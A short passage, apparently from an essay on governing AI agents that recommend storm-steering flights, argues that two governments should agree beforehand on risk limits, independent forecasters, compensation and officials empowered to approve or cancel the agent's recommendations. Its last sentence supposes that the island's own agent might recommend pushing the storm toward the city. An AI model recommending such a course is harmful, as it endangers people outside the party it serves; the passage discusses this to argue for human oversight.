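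The two governments could have reached a better decision before the season by agreeing on the largest added risk either would accept, choosing an independent forecasting group, setting aside money for compensation and naming officials who could cancel a flight at any hour. The agent's recommendation would then go to people who already had the authority to approve or reject it. The agreement would also have to cover the island's own agent, which might otherwise recommend pushing the storm back toward the city.
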